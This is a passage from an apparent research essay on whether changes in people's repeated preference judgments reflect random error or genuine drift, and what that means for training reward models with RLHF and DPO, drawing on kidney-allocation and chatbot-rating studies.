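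A developer with dated labels could choose γ by holding out the newest batch, training on the earlier ones with several values of γ, and keeping the value whose model best predicts the held-out labels. If that value is close to 1, either preferences have changed little or there are too few labels to detect the change. To distinguish these two cases, the developer could ask the same people to judge the same responses again.

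## How much people's answers change when they are asked again

People sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again, even though nothing relevant has happened in between. A developer who has old comparisons relabelled could mistake these changes for preference drift. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how common such changes are by asking people to make the same choices up to ten times. Participants chose between kidney patients, not chatbot answers, but the choices had the same form as the comparisons in preference training.

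### Repeated choices between kidney patients

Participants read about two hypothetical patients and chose which one should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, expected gain in life years, number of dependents and past violent crimes. A session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients' positions to make repeats harder to recognize.

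Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 of them completed all five. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and all five took a little over eight days.

For each repeated comparison, Keswani and colleagues counted how often a participant went against their own more frequent choice. On average, participants did so 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. This rate was lowest when seven of the eight features favored the same patient and higher when the features were evenly balanced.

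A smaller study by some of the same researchers, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), had similar results. People changed their answers about 10 to 18 percent of the time for controversial choices between kidney patients, and about 1 percent of the time or less when nearly everyone agreed. People are no more consistent about money and risk. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) cites an average consistency of 75 to 85 percent for risky choices.

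### Random error or drift

A rate of 20 percent doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person with a constant reward margin of 1.39 between two options chooses the less preferred one 20 percent of the time. With a margin of 2.75, they choose it 6 percent of the time. Constant rewards can therefore produce the whole range that Keswani and colleagues observed.

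Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes are not just random noise, because participants changed their answers more often when a choice was difficult for them, when they weighed more features and when they took longer to decide. But the Bradley-Terry model also predicts more random error for difficult choices, since their margins are small. Part of the link between difficulty and changed answers also comes from how the researchers measured difficulty. They estimated it from each participant's other answers, and someone who answers erratically gets small estimated margins, which make every choice look difficult.

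The model that RLHF and DPO fit already includes random error, which averages out with enough labels, even if old labels aren't discounted. Drift changes the reward itself, so adding more old labels can't correct for it.

Asking the same question twice in one session helps separate random error from real changes in preference. In *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) assume that a person's true preferences stay the same within a block of trials, so two different answers to the same question in one block must be due to random error. Different answers in different blocks may also reflect a change in true preferences.

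We can apply this idea to the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose a person chooses the first option with probability p₁ in one session and p₂ in another, and each answer is independent given these probabilities. Two answers from the same session differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Two answers from different sessions differ with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). If we subtract the average of the two within-session rates from the between-session rate, we get

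excess disagreement = (p₁ − p₂)².

Without drift the excess is zero, however careless people are. For a margin that starts at 1, we calculate:

| Margin in the later session | Answers differ within a session | Answers differ between sessions | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.3% | 39.3% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 40.2% | 40.3% | 0.04 points |
| 0 | 44.7% | 50.0% | 5.3 points |
| −1 | 39.3% | 60.7% | 21.4 points |

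The test detects reversals well but is nearly useless for small drift. A developer would need more than ten million repeated answers of each kind to detect the change from 1 to 0.9. Comparing the share of people who choose the first option at each date would take only about 4,000 labels per date, but it would miss changes that cancel out across people.

The test also fails if people remember their first answer and repeat it. Within-session disagreement would then be too low, and random error between sessions would look like drift.

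Keswani and colleagues asked each repeated question twice per session, so they have the data for this test. But they report a single rate that combines repeats within and between sessions, so we can't tell how much of the 6 to 20 percent is drift.

Psychologists who study risky choices have used the design more fully. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) asked each question twice in each of 30 sessions to estimate each person's error rates. *MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2020) describes a model in which true preferences drift over time and each answer also contains random error. Both parts seem necessary. In some earlier experiments, some people reversed all twenty of their choices from one block to the next, which independent random errors would almost never produce.

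### Signs of drift within a week

Keswani and colleagues also looked for drift in a second way. They fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's 60 answers in each session, then checked how often the models from two sessions predicted the same choice. Agreement fell as the time between sessions increased, but only weakly, with a Spearman correlation of −0.12. (A Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings match, from −1 to 1.)

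Much of the disagreement between such models comes from fitting them to so few answers. Boerstler and colleagues tested this with simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without error. In the larger of their two experiments, models from different sessions agreed on 88.6 percent of predictions for simulated participants and 79.6 percent for real ones. So more than half of the disagreement between real participants' models could arise even if the participants were perfectly consistent. The remaining 9 percentage points include random error as well as any drift.

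Estimation error and random error don't explain why agreement falls as sessions get further apart, unless one of them also changes between sessions. But a warm-up effect could explain the fall. If people were still learning the task in the first session and then settled down, models from that session would differ from all later ones. Every pair of sessions four apart includes the first session, but only a quarter of neighboring pairs do, so agreement would fall as the gap grew even if nothing changed after the first session.

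Keswani and colleagues then divided the participants into four groups, splitting them near the median on both measures of stability:

| Answers to repeated questions | Models from different sessions | Participants | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer features |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied on fewer features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Little change, many features throughout |
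| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Many features, with changing weights |

The group sizes don't tell us how common instability is, because a median split always labels about half of the participants unstable.

The first two groups provide better evidence of real change. Their decisions became simpler over the sessions, as they relied more on the feature that mattered most to them. Random error would not be expected to push people in one direction. The evidence for the last group is weaker. Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between the session number and the shift in feature weights, but their measure adds up the squared changes between consecutive sessions, so it can never fall. Errors in estimating the weights would also make it rise.

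### The effect on trained models

Keswani and colleagues tested how instability affects trained models. They fitted a small neural network to each participant's choices, using the Bradley-Terry model, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on half of everyone's answers. The personal networks' error rate was 0.16 higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. For GPT-2 the difference was 0.05, although GPT-2 made more errors than the personal networks in every group.

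Random error alone could explain these differences. If one person answers against a constant preference 5 percent of the time and another does so 20 percent of the time, even a perfect model of both will have an error rate 15 percentage points higher for the second person.

A further test is more informative about drift. The researchers trained each person's network on one session and tested it on all later sessions. If the errors were only random, the error rate would not depend on how much time had passed. For the least stable group, it rose with the number of comparisons since training. The rise was statistically significant for networks trained on the first, third or fourth session, and not quite significant for those trained on the second. From the regression in the paper's appendix, we estimate that the error of networks trained on the first session rose by about 4 percentage points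 between the 10th and the 240th later comparison for the least stable group, and by about 2 points for the most stable group.

One of the three positive results probably has little to do with drift over days. Only one session followed the fourth, so the error of networks trained on the fourth session must have risen within a single sitting. Tiredness is a more likely cause than a change of values.

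### Individual changes and a shared reward

RLHF and DPO usually fit one reward to the labels of many people, so changes in individual preferences affect the reward only if they don't cancel out. Suppose 16 percent of annotators switch from the first response to the second between two dates, and another 16 percent switch the other way. Nearly a third have changed their minds, but the share who prefer each response stays the same, and so does the fitted margin. Keswani and colleagues measured changes in individuals, so their results are more relevant to a model trained for one person, which would need to follow that person's changes.

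Repeated answers also help show whether a nearly even split comes from indifference or from disagreement between people, which one label per person can't show. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' comparisons, participants chose the first patient 52.9 percent of the time. That gives a Bradley-Terry margin of 0.12 for the group as a whole, which suggests that people were almost indifferent. But individuals made their own more frequent choice 86.4 percent of the time on average, which gives a margin of about 1.85. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people with firm and opposite preferences.

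### Which changes should a system follow?

The formal objectives for choosing a moment don't determine which of a person's answers a system should follow. Keswani and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on why the person changed. They think a system should follow changes that come from reflection or new values, but not those that come from tiredness or inattention.

Some participants came to rely on fewer features during the study, and their choices don't show whether their early or later answers are the better guide to their preferences. They may have been tired and taken a shortcut, which would favor the early answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor the later ones.

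The less stable participants may also have changed their answers for different reasons. If they had not yet formed a view, the developer should keep asking and wait. If they deliberately reweighed every feature each time, the developer could follow their current preferences and point out the inconsistencies to them. Boerstler and colleagues mention a third possibility, that someone who considers two patients equally deserving may alternate between them without having changed their mind.

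Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough and that researchers should also collect people's reasons. We think researchers could also learn part of the answer by timing their questions better. Tiredness should build up during a session and wear off before the next one, whereas a considered simplification should persist. Comparing answers within and between sessions would separate temporary changes from lasting ones, but a lasting change isn't necessarily one to follow, since Bob's taste for conspiracy theories might also last until the next session.

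### Judging a model's answers again

The kidney study covers only days, so it provides little evidence about how preferences change over the life of a deployed model. Its participants were laypeople making hypothetical moral choices, and doctors or real patients might answer differently. They also received no new information between sessions, so the study had nothing like the safety warning about the painkiller. People who return for three sessions and pass every attention check are probably more careful than average, so other annotators may be less consistent.

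The most relevant study of chatbot answers we found is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Its participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68 percent). This happened in 73.9 percent of comparisons where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6 percent where they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

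If every pair had the same margin, 68 percent agreement between a participant's two answers would correspond to a margin of 1.39. That margin gives a 20 percent rate on Keswani and colleagues' measure, so the chatbot comparisons were about as unstable as the hardest kidney choices. Some participants may have switched to or from a tie instead of reversing their preference, because they could also rate the two chatbot responses about the same. The chatbot study had no repeats within a session, so we can't separate random error from drift.

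People may also revise their opinion of an answer once they have used it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for measuring this. A browser extension prompts users to rate a chatbot conversation right away, then again when an email on a similar topic suggests they may have acted on the advice. In a two-week trial, eight participants produced 71 pairs of ratings, taken 44 hours apart on average.

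Trust changed in 40 of the 71 pairs and fell in 32 of those. It was the only dimension with a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and the result would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing five dimensions. The interviews help explain some of the revisions. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, and then learned that the policy had been repealed. This participant's revision came from knowing more about the answer, not from random error or a change in taste.

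The email in the trial doesn't prove that anyone acted on the advice, and asking users whether they would now rate the conversation differently may encourage them to revise their rating. Participants rated one answer at a time, so the ratings can't show whether the margin between two answers changed. To measure that, researchers would need people to compare two answers, act on one of them, and then compare both again.

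Some repeated judgments may not reflect a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, and found 44 cases in which an annotator rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Because the researchers selected cases where the scores differed, the 44 cases don't show how often such differences occur. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, meaning responses from people with no real opinion.

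In a comparison, a person without an opinion looks like someone with a margin of zero. If 30 percent of annotators choose at random and the rest have a margin of 1, the pooled margin is 0.67. The fitted reward still ranks the responses correctly but understates the margin of the people with an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues object that inconsistency isn't always neutral. In a second dataset, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. The scale may explain some of this gap, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

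We searched but found no study in which the same people compared the same language-model responses again after several months. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. They also cite a 1964 study of political opinion in which many people's answers months apart were essentially random.

Studies of other kinds of annotation give only indirect evidence. In Shvets's *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), one expert annotated three Sumerian myths twice, several months apart. The expert divided the texts at much the same places both times but labelled the parts differently. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled the same texts before and after a long annotation job. Their agreement with themselves averaged 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Some of the changes may have been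 improvements, because the annotators had gained experience in between.

Developers who buy labels in regular batches could collect the missing data themselves. They could ask the same annotators to label a few hundred old pairs twice in each of several batches over a year. This would be enough to distinguish a widespread reversal of preferences from random error, but not to detect small drift.
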